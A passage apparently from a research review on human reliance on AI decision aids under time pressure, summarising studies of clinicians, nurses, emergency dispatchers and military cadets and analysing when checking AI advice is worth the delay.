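Experience made more difference than time pressure to how much weight pathologists gave the AI's advice. Each step up a four-step scale of experience was associated with 0.06 less weight, so those with over 15 years' experience gave the advice about 0.18 less weight than those with under five. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident once they had its help relied on it more. A clinician might therefore be confident because of their own skill or because the AI's advice reassured them. Experience is also an imperfect safeguard, since a veteran who gives all advice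 less weight will ignore some good advice too.

Evidence from soldiers is thinner. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 15 seconds or four to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase reliance on the AI and so change the decisions, but they reported no effect of time or AI on how often people attacked. Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with the longer limit and 71 with the shorter one. These small shifts in a simulation suggest that a hurried officer with an AI may feel a little less responsible for the decision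 even when the decision is the same.

### Why the order of advice matters

Researchers disagree about whether hurried people rely on machines more or less. In a 2022 luggage-screening study, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Salatino and colleagues cite it to warn that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues list the same study among those in which reliance fell.

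The findings conflict much less if time pressure makes people stay with whatever came first, which is how Mastrianni and colleagues interpret the experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed the AI's prediction at the start, so people with little time stayed with it. Cao and colleagues asked for an answer before giving advice, so people with little time stayed with their own answer. The pathology study belongs with the experiments that gave advice first, because the AI's estimate appeared with the image and participants had made their own first estimates too long before to be anchored much by them.

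In the alien puzzles, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice became slightly more over-reliant under the timer, though anchoring on their own answer should have made them less so. Swaroop and colleagues say the effect probably depends on which stage the timer limits. People have less reason to defend a first answer they rushed, but they also have less chance to change it if they have to rush the revision. The timer in their study limited both stages. Some of the increase may not be reliance, since a hurried person could reach the same second-best medicine as the AI without its help.

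Even without a deadline, professionals respond differently to AI advice if they record their own judgement before seeing it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Committing first therefore helps protect people from bad advice, but it also makes them benefit less from good advice.

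The same deadline can therefore cause opposite errors in the two running examples. In the trauma simulation, many clinicians had settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared, so the more likely error was to ignore good advice. If a strike cell's screen already labels a house as a weapons store when the officer first looks at it, the officer is more likely to err by accepting a wrong label.

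Whether people should think first or see the advice first may also depend on how much time they have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision in either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a language model from the start, and others only in the last third of the time or not at all. Those who had the model from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. Claire Fu, who described the work for the University of Chicago, reports that people with early access added few arguments of their own even when they had plenty of time. Writing an essay is very different from running a resuscitation, and even the shorter limit was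 10 minutes. Still, the result counts against any rule that people should always think first or always see the advice first.

### When a check is worth the delay

A person who has received advice can act on it or spend time checking it. Checking pays when:

chance that the aid is wrong × share of errors that the check catches × harm avoided > minutes spent × harm per minute of delay

Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases like this one, a two-minute check catches 70% of its errors, and catching an error avoids 20 units of harm. On average, the check prevents 10% × 70% × 20 = 1.4 units of harm. If each minute of delay causes 0.5 units of harm, the two-minute delay causes 1 unit and the check is worth doing. If each minute causes 1 unit, the delay causes 2 units and the clinician should act on the advice without checking it. The break-even point is 0.7 units a minute.

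Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on the case. If the patient is a toddler and the aid is wrong for 20% of toddlers, the gain from checking doubles to 2.8 units, and the check is worthwhile even at the faster rate of loss. But if an officer checks a targeting tool against the same drone video that the tool used, the check might catch only 20% of errors. The gain would then be 0.4 units, which is too small to justify the check at either rate.

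A short check can be worthwhile even when a long one is not. Participants in Rastogi's first experiment caught 19 percentage points more of the planted errors when they had 15 extra seconds. If a clinician gained as much from 15 seconds, the benefit would be 10% × 19% × 20 = 0.38 units, more than the 0.25 units lost to the delay at 1 unit a minute. The 0.38 is optimistic because the researchers chose errors that participants had the knowledge to spot.

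The rule also assumes that a check never makes things worse, but people sometimes reject good advice after looking again. If the two-minute check led the clinician to overturn 5% of correct recommendations, at 20 units of harm each, it would lose 90% × 5% × 20 = 0.9 units. The net gain would fall from 1.4 to 0.5, and the check would no longer be worthwhile at either rate. This is a realistic worry, since people in Rastogi's second experiment who had 10 seconds for each prediction that the AI was confident about still rejected about 14% of the correct ones.

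Rastogi and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of time among many AI-assisted decisions. They proved that if extra time helps people with the AI's doubtful predictions but not its confident ones, the best policy is to spend as little time as possible on the confident predictions and the rest on the doubtful ones. When they tested this with 10 seconds for confident predictions and 25 for doubtful ones, overall accuracy was about 61%, the same as when they divided the time evenly or at random. The policy helped only when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high, which suggests that extra time is of little use to people who don't know why they have it. People in that group were right in 43.8% of the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that saw advice.

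The policy also depends on the aid's confidence being accurate. If the aid is confident but wrong about a kind of patient that is rare in its data, it would direct the clinician's attention away from the cases that most need checking. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some time for human review even when the AI is confident.

### Real and self-imposed urgency

To apply the rule for checking, people must estimate how much harm a delay would do, and they can easily overestimate it. Some urgency comes from the situation itself, as when a child is losing blood from a torn spleen or a missile is incoming. In other cases, the organisation has set the deadline through its staffing, quotas or plans.

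Time pressure in pathology is mostly of the second kind. Rosbach and colleagues note that in practice it comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown. The tissue on a slide will look the same in 10 minutes. If pathologists accept the AI's figure because 60 more slides are waiting, the hospital could reduce the pressure by hiring staff or allowing a longer wait for results. A queue can still be an emergency. In a crowded emergency department, two minutes spent checking one patient's result are two minutes that someone else waits, and the risk to that person should count as a risk of delay. But the department can shorten the queue by changing the rota, while it cannot slow a haemorrhage that way.

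In targeting, the two kinds of urgency are easy to confuse. The men with the crates may really leave the house within minutes. Delay may then do almost no harm until they go, when the opportunity is lost. A bridge or a fixed depot will usually be there tomorrow, and if an officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike on it because the plan calls for 40 strikes that day, the urgency comes from the plan. An army can have good reasons for speed, since an enemy who has time to recover may attack again. Someone should then be able to say what the enemy would do with another 10 minutes. The pilots above the Afghan convoy asked this kind of question before they chose to wait.

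Hurrying may also become a habit. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. Those who began without a timer worked significantly faster in their second untimed block than in their first, after a timed block in between. Practice probably explains some of this, but the researchers suspect that people learned a quick way of working and kept it, even where it made them less accurate. If so, staff whose hospital or headquarters rushes them through routine decisions may also rush the decisions they have time for.

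## How clinicians use advice in emergencies

Wrong advice badly misled nurses in one recent experiment but had little visible effect on surgeons and physicians in another. The two groups saw different kinds of cases and received the advice at different points. When hospitals and emergency call centres have tried decision aids with real patients, staff have sometimes ignored good advice, so an accurate aid made no clear difference.

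### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested a tool that warns nurses when a patient is likely to need emergency care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases on a screen that showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, then rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

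The participants used four versions of the screen. One had no AI. Another showed a prediction of the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency care, and a third had annotations highlighting the data most relevant to the patient's condition. The last had both the prediction and the annotations.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most accurate. They performed 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

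These percentages compare the change in nurses' concern with the gap between their ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. They are not percentages of correct answers. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. An accurate prediction that improves performance by 60% raises concern for an emergency patient by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A misleading prediction that worsens performance by 100% lowers it by 3 points, to 4, the same as for a non-emergency patient. At 120%, it falls to 3.4, so the nurse is less worried about the emergency patient than about a non-emergency one.

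The nurses had the skill to avoid these mistakes, since without AI they easily handled the cases that the algorithm did poorly on. In principle, the nurses and the algorithm could have made up for each other's weaknesses. But follow-up analyses suggested that nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses assessed the patient, not that the nurses were lazy or had chosen to leave the decision to the software.

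Adding annotations that pointed nurses to the data they needed to check the prediction made no significant difference, even when that data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar effect to the predictions, but a weaker one. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo told the university that this indicator "swept everything else away". Nurses might have given the evidence more weight if the prediction had been less prominent, but the experiment did not test this.

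An aid like this could still look good on average. The middle of each range is roughly a 60% gain from an accurate prediction and a 108% loss from a misleading one. If one prediction in ten is misleading and the rest are accurate, the average gain is 90% × 60 − 10% × 108, or about 43%. The average falls to zero only when about 36% of predictions are misleading. This calculation is simplified, because real predictions also fall between these extremes. But a hospital that saw only the 43% average would not know that the tool had made nurses unable to recognise an emergency in one case in ten. Morey and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test people and software together and report results separately for good, mediocre and poor advice.

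The ratings also measured concern rather than action. A nurse who rates a patient 4 might still look in on them, or change their mind when a colleague calls. Although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced nurses would respond.

### Trauma clinicians with a late recommendation

The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues tested more experienced people on harder cases. It recruited 35 participants from six American health systems, with 20 working in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. About two-thirds were still in training as residents or fellows. The researchers dropped one physician's answers because of technical problems. For each of 12 injured children, the remaining 34 participants decided whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed brain surgery.

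Each participant had no aid for three of the children, the information display for three, and the display with recommendations for six. The researchers controlled the recommendations so that each participant received nine correct and three wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. To make the errors believable, they gave wrong recommendations only for decisions that a statistical model had rated as borderline.

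Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when they had recommendations and information than when they had no aid (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Odds are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. If clinicians are right in 56 of 100 cases without help, their odds are 56/44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 1.80 gives odds of 2.29, or being right about 70% of the time. The raw improvement was a little smaller, because the odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between clinicians and cases.

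The information display alone had an odds ratio of 1.26 (interval 0.79 to 1.98), so it may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. Recommendations did not clearly help more than information alone, with an odds ratio of 1.44 (interval 0.96 to 2.14) for that comparison. This experiment therefore does not show that clinicians need a recommendation, or that a good summary of the facts is useless to them.

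Another reason for caution is that most clinicians had settled on their final answer before the recommendations appeared at the end of the narration.

| | Correct, if settled during the narration | Correct, if settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The last two groups of cases had the same kind of display until the narration ended. Yet clinicians who settled early were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases without them. The recommendations cannot have influenced those answers because nobody had seen them yet. Part of the gap arises because clinicians who corrected an early mistake after seeing the advice count in the right-hand column, but only 16 did so, too few to explain all of it. Chance or an easier mix of cases may explain the rest, and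 could also explain part of the overall benefit.

Clinicians were due to receive correct recommendations in 306 decisions, but in 103 of them they moved on before the recommendation appeared. In 66 of the remaining 203, the clinician had already chosen a wrong answer when the correct advice appeared. They changed to the right answer in 15 of those decisions and kept the wrong one in 51.

Clinicians were due to receive wrong advice in 102 decisions and saw it in 71. In 31 of those 71 cases, the clinician already had the right answer when the advice appeared, and only two switched to the wrong one. In another six cases, the clinician gave a wrong answer for the first time after seeing the advice. Clinicians ended with a wrong answer in 34 of the 71 cases, but in 26 of these they had chosen it before the advice appeared. Counting every agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance would therefore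 greatly overstate the problem, although the advice may have discouraged some of those 26 from reconsidering.

So under-reliance was the more common error here. Of the participants who described how they used the recommendations, 18 said they considered them and 12 said they ignored them. An emergency physician found disagreement useful even when the AI was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found disagreement "discomfiting" and objected that nobody had explained how the AI was trained. In an earlier survey by the same team, 17 of 19 physicians wanted an aid to recommend a treatment, but only three wanted details of the model's performance. People may become interested in a system's record only after the system contradicts them.

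Participants worried less about the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". But a summary can also mislead, for example by drawing attention to the wrong finding. The display in this experiment marked abnormal results but did not show which examinations the team still had to do. A clinician who saw no abnormal finding for the abdomen might not notice that nobody had examined it.

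### Why wrong advice did less damage in the trauma experiment

The most likely reason is the order in which people received the facts and the advice. The nurses saw the prediction on the same screen as the patient's data, so it could influence how they read that data. Most of the trauma clinicians had chosen an answer before they saw the recommendation. This fits the earlier experiments, in which hurried people tended to stay with whatever came first. Choosing early would also explain why the trauma clinicians made so little use of correct advice, since it made them less responsive to any recommendation, good or bad.

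The experiments also differed in which patients the bad advice concerned. In the nursing experiment, the most misleading predictions were about patients whom nurses would have judged easily on their own, so the advice could greatly reduce their accuracy. In the trauma experiment, the wrong recommendations were about borderline children, and clinicians without an aid were right only slightly more than half the time across all their decisions. When clinicians would otherwise be close to guessing, wrong advice can't make their decisions much worse unless they follow nearly all of it.

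The two studies also measured different things. A nurse could move from 7 to 5 on the scale and still treat the patient the same way. The trauma experiment counted clinicians as unaffected if they became less sure about giving blood but still chose to give it, so wrong advice may have influenced more of them than the two who changed their answers.

Experience may not make surgeons and physicians harder to mislead than students. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the software's mistakes. In the pathology experiment described earlier, though, experienced staff gave the advice less weight.

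The trauma result, two of 31 decisions (6%), rests on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in five. Researchers could test whether order is the main cause by showing trauma clinicians the same wrong recommendations at the start of a case. Mastrianni and colleagues note that a recommendation may have to come early if the team's delay in deciding is what harms the patient. If order matters as much as it seems to, a wrong early recommendation would do more harm than their experiment found.

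### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises over the phone that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller to start chest compressions and fetch a defibrillator. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of whether software could help the nurses and paramedics who answer emergency calls in Copenhagen. The software analysed each call and every second updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest. Once the estimate passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

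For 16 months, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw each alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had flagged a cardiac arrest and a national register later confirmed it.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

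None of these differences was statistically significant. The software flagged the arrests after about 1.4 minutes, some 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them. Across all the calls it processed, it caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Even so, dispatchers performed about the same with the alerts as without them. The trial measured only what dispatchers did, so it does not show whether the alerts saved anyone.

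The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues made it large enough to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but the dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to a gain of about seven points. A gain of that size could matter a great deal in a city that handles 130,000 emergency calls a year.

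Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 arrests after the software had alerted them. These misses don't necessarily show that dispatchers relied on the software too little, since about 82% of all the alerts were false because cardiac arrest accounted for fewer than 1% of the calls. Dispatchers also hear the caller and form their own opinion, so whether they should follow an alert depends on how often the software is right when it disagrees with them.

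A rough estimate from the trial's figures is that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had followed every alert in both groups. They would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to another 1,519 calls that did not need it. So when the software flagged an arrest and the dispatcher saw no need for a full response, the software was right in about 54 of 1,573 cases, or 3.4%. Under the threshold rule from earlier, following the alert in such cases is worthwhile if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending a needless response.

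Many people would accept that exchange, since a patient in cardiac arrest will die without help and the extra responses would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. But a physician driving to a false alarm can't reach someone else. An individual dispatcher cannot easily weigh this during a call, and dispatchers will learn to trust their own judgment instead if the alert is wrong 28 out of 29 times when they disagree with it. If the service wants dispatchers to accept that many false alarms, it has to require them to follow the alert and provide enough vehicles.

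Dispatchers might also use an alert without accepting or rejecting it. For example, it could prompt them to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally. Asking takes a few seconds, so it would be worth doing at a much lower probability than sending a physician. The protocol in the trial instead tied acceptance to the response that used the most resources.

### Why people stop responding to alerts

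Staff who receive many false or irrelevant alerts may start to ignore them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. It is a well-known complaint about software that screens for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a 2020 nursing paper, describes how nurses get tired of these alerts after repeated interruptions about patients who are clearly not at risk. A nurse who ignores the next alert may be making a reasonable guess from experience, but the patient may be one of the few who do have sepsis.

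The number of alerts was probably not the main problem in Copenhagen, since dispatchers saw only 2,581 in 16 months, or about five a day across the whole centre. A bigger problem may have been that they had little reason to believe an alert that contradicted them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher could not see, for instance, that a caller's description of gasping, which people often mistake for breathing, had triggered an alert. The nursing experiment is a reason not to expect too much of explanations, but nurses there followed wrong predictions despite the evidence beside them. An explanation might do more for people who are inclined to ignore the software.

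People respond less to an aid that often gives false alarms, so making it more sensitive can reduce the number of patients it helps. Suppose one version of a sepsis alert catches 85% of cases, but has so many false alarms that nurses act on only half of its alerts. It would then lead nurses to act on 42.5% of cases. A stricter version catches only 70% of cases, but nurses act on 90% of its alerts, so it would lead them to act on 63% of cases. A developer who tested the two versions on stored records would choose the first because it catches more cases.

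*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (2026) reports that, in earlier reviews of nursing research, a tool's clinical benefit depended more on how well it fitted into nurses' work than on its accuracy. Accurate tools that disrupted the work or added to alert fatigue brought no benefit. The paper also reports that commercial sepsis models performed much worse across real hospitals than they had during development, so some of the alerts nurses learned to ignore were less reliable than the hospital had expected when it bought the software.

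### Warnings that helped patients

Results have been better where an alert brings staff together to look at a patient. At Stanford Hospital, a model uses vital signs, health records and laboratory results to predict which patients are about to get worse. Armitage (2024) explains in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* that the model alerts a patient's physicians and nurses together. The alert gives them a reason to discuss what each may have noticed and leaves them to decide whether to change the patient's care. OR Manager reports that a study of the model covered nearly 10,000 patients and found a 10.4% decrease in deterioration events.

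Those events included transfers to intensive care, which makes the result harder to interpret. A transfer can mean that a patient got worse, but it is also a decision by staff. If an alert leads staff to treat a patient earlier on the ward, transfers may fall. If it leads them to decide that the patient needs closer care, transfers may rise, which could be just as good for the patient.

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often, sometimes before the vital signs clearly change. CONCERN, another warning system, uses the frequency and timing of these checks to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Rossetti et al. (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested the system in a trial that randomly assigned groups of patients,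 rather than individuals, to care with or without it. Sarah Rossetti, the first author, told Columbia that the system speeds up interventions and saves lives.

A trial of this kind is much stronger evidence than a study of accuracy alone, because it compares outcomes for patients whose teams had the aid with outcomes for patients whose teams did not. CONCERN may work partly because it alerts physicians to something the nurses already suspect, and so reinforces a colleague's judgement instead of competing with it. But if nurses come to rely on the score and check patients less often unless it is high, the model will lose the signal it depends on.

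Teams using the CONCERN scores also have more time than a team resuscitating a trauma patient. When an hourly score rises, they can examine the patient and order a test before deciding. Neither this trial nor the Stanford study shows that a warning would work as well for someone who has to act within seconds.

In stroke care, some software is meant to save time without making a treatment decision. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, specialists can often remove it, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. The software can look for the blockage as soon as the scan is complete and alert the specialists on their phones. The specialists still read the scan themselves, so a false alarm mainly just interrupts them. A missed blockage could do more harm if staff took the lack of an alert to mean the scan was clear.

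Other hospitals have adopted models based on accuracy checks. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation tested its model for adult patients on new cases throughout 2024, put it into use in May 2025 and has been extending it across Duke's hospitals. The institute reports that the predictions performed strongly. Testing on new patients is sensible because some sepsis models have performed badly in new settings. But the Copenhagen software was as accurate on live calls as on recordings, and dispatchers still did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests.

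### Emergency call centres adopt AI

Use of AI in emergency call centres is growing faster than this evidence. In a survey of 740 American emergency communications staff (Carey, 2026, *Survey*), 42% of centres were using, testing or evaluating AI. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks, such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. These tasks are easier places to start because a person usually has time to correct a mistake, though an error in translating an emergency call could lead dispatchers to send the wrong help.

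Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical emergency calls in 2023. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) says the department used it for more than two years without telling the public. A 2019 memo had warned that callers' accents, disabilities or race could bias such software, and EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that nobody addressed the warning before the launch. Experts have urged the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

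A good average could hide a bias against some accents, as it hid the toddlers in the earlier example. Suppose software recognizes speech well in nine calls out of ten, and catches 90% of cardiac arrests in those calls but only 60% in the rest. It would catch 87% overall, which looks excellent. But a dispatcher who has learned to expect an alert may be slower to suspect an arrest without one, and alerts would be missing most often for callers whom the dispatcher may also find harder to understand. On these figures, a trial with 654 arrests, like the one in Copenhagen, would include only about 65 from poorly recognized calls, so it could fail to detect even a serious difference.

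### When the software diagnoses better than doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system, in an announcement entitled Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system works through a simulated case step by step. It asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

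| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases are more relevant here, and a lead of 33 percentage points is too large to dismiss. The physicians worked alone, though, whereas hospitals would normally bring in specialists for the hardest cases. In another *Science* paper from 2026, researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on real patients whom an emergency department had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's symptoms stemmed from their history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body.

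These studies show that software can now make better diagnoses than individual doctors from the same kind of information. They do not measure how much better a team would do with the software's advice while a patient is deteriorating. The benefit to the team depends on several things besides accuracy:

errors corrected = errors the team would make × share with correct advice × share where the advice arrives in time × share where the team changes its mind

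The trauma experiment gives a rough idea of how much more accurate advice and greater acceptance of it would each help. Without an aid, clinicians were wrong in about 44 of 100 decisions. About 66% of the correct recommendations appeared before the clinician had moved on, and when one did, clinicians who had a wrong answer changed it 23% of the time. An aid that was always correct would therefore have fixed 44 × 100% × 66% × 23%, or about seven errors. One that was right 80% of the time would have fixed five or six. Raising the aid's accuracy from 80% to 100% would thus fix about one more error per 100 decisions, while getting clinicians to accept correct advice twice as often would fix about six more.

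The figures come from a small simulation. Clinicians might listen more to software with an outstanding record, but they might then also follow its mistakes more often, as the nurses did. The calculation also leaves out people who wait for the advice before they answer, and the software's accuracy matters more for them.

In a simulation, MAI-DxO can order a test and receive the result at once, but in a resuscitation room somebody has to draw the blood while others keep the patient breathing. Hou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. They still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case afterwards. An aid that needs someone to type in findings or read out a long explanation would put more strain on communication and memory, which stress had already weakened.

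Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, the researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. That will show whether it remains accurate with real patients, who may forget symptoms or describe them badly. To learn whether it helps teams in emergencies, researchers would also need to give its advice to some teams and not others, as the Copenhagen researchers did, and compare the teams' actions and their patients' outcomes.

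## How people use advice when identifying targets

In simulated targeting tasks, members of the public often gave up a correct answer because a machine disagreed, while military cadets did so less often. Real crews have made errors with both accurate and inaccurate information. In 1988, the crew of a US warship misread accurate data and shot down an airliner, and in 2003, US missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft that their systems had misidentified.

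### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 seconds for each of five test aircraft and 7 seconds for each of five harder ones with more features hidden.

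After most of their first answers, participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They read on screen that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. They could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice would contradict about half of all first answers, so people may have switched to the advised answer in as many as 46% of disagreements.

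The main finding is that people with some background in AI, but not the most, changed their answers most often when the advice came from an AI. The researchers scored background from knowledge questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and AI products. The rate of changed answers was about 20% among people with the least background, rose to 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot recognise its limits.

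The numbers fit that account but don't establish it. They include every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so a rate of 25% is not necessarily worse than 16%. A further, more informative analysis showed that, among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. However, few participants were at the top of the AI background scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully.

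The participants were also barely better than chance, identifying 2.65 of the five practice aircraft on average when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following advice, and has good reason to follow an adviser who has supposedly trained for the job. Participants took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time in response to AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

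The description of the AI mainly affected people who already viewed the technology favourably. They were more likely to follow an algorithm described as extensively tested. The description had little effect on people who trusted AI less, so an army may not win over sceptical users by publishing test results.

### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

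| | Cadets | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates for changing answers, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the young adults. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the young adults.

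The last two rows cover only the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice. Both rows are percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the figures make over-reliance look rarer than it was. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the young adults, based on the researchers' statistical model. The model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill at the task doesn't seem to explain the gap.

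Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were better at resisting bad advice but just as reluctant to accept good advice. The claim about good advice is doubtful. Participants were counted as wrongly rejecting good advice in 45% of all rounds, which is about 90% of the rounds with good advice if the advice was right about half the time. They can't have wrongly rejected it that often, because many of them had the right answer to begin with. The count appears to include everyone who left their answer unchanged, even if they already agreed with the AI.

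A rough correction for how often each group started out wrong suggests that cadets also made better use of good advice. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, then in 100 rounds with right advice, the young adults would have started with 48 wrong answers and corrected about 10, while the cadets would have started with 23 and corrected about 11. The size of the difference is very uncertain, because the time limit probably lowered everyone's accuracy and the split between right and wrong advice may not have been exactly even. Still, the published rates are not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm.

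Cadets also paid attention to how the screen described the adviser. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The young adults changed 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible, but in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. In the field, the trust of an officer who relied on such descriptions would be only as well calibrated as the claims supplied with the software. For example, a tool that passed extensive tests in a desert might be much less reliable over a city.

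It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, and West Point teaches all its cadets about decision-making and AI. But in the researchers' own model, people's background in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. If West Point's training made the difference, the reason may be that it taught cadets to check things or to stand by a judgement, rather than that it taught them about AI.

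The two groups also differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The young adults came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets may also have taken the task more seriously because they expect to make such decisions one day. But they are still students, and the results may not hold for a serving officer who has used one system every day for a year.

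### What cadets say about AI

The cadets and the young adults scored almost the same on the researchers' overall measure of trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1, but their answers to individual statements were quite different. The figures below are the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| | Cadets | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI is exciting | +80 | +62 |
| AI is dangerous | +36 | +16 |
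| AI is sinister | −33 | +7 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −7 | +27 |

The cadets were both keener on AI and more worried about it, but averaging the answers hides this. They were clearly more sceptical on the statement about accuracy, which is the closest to what the task required.

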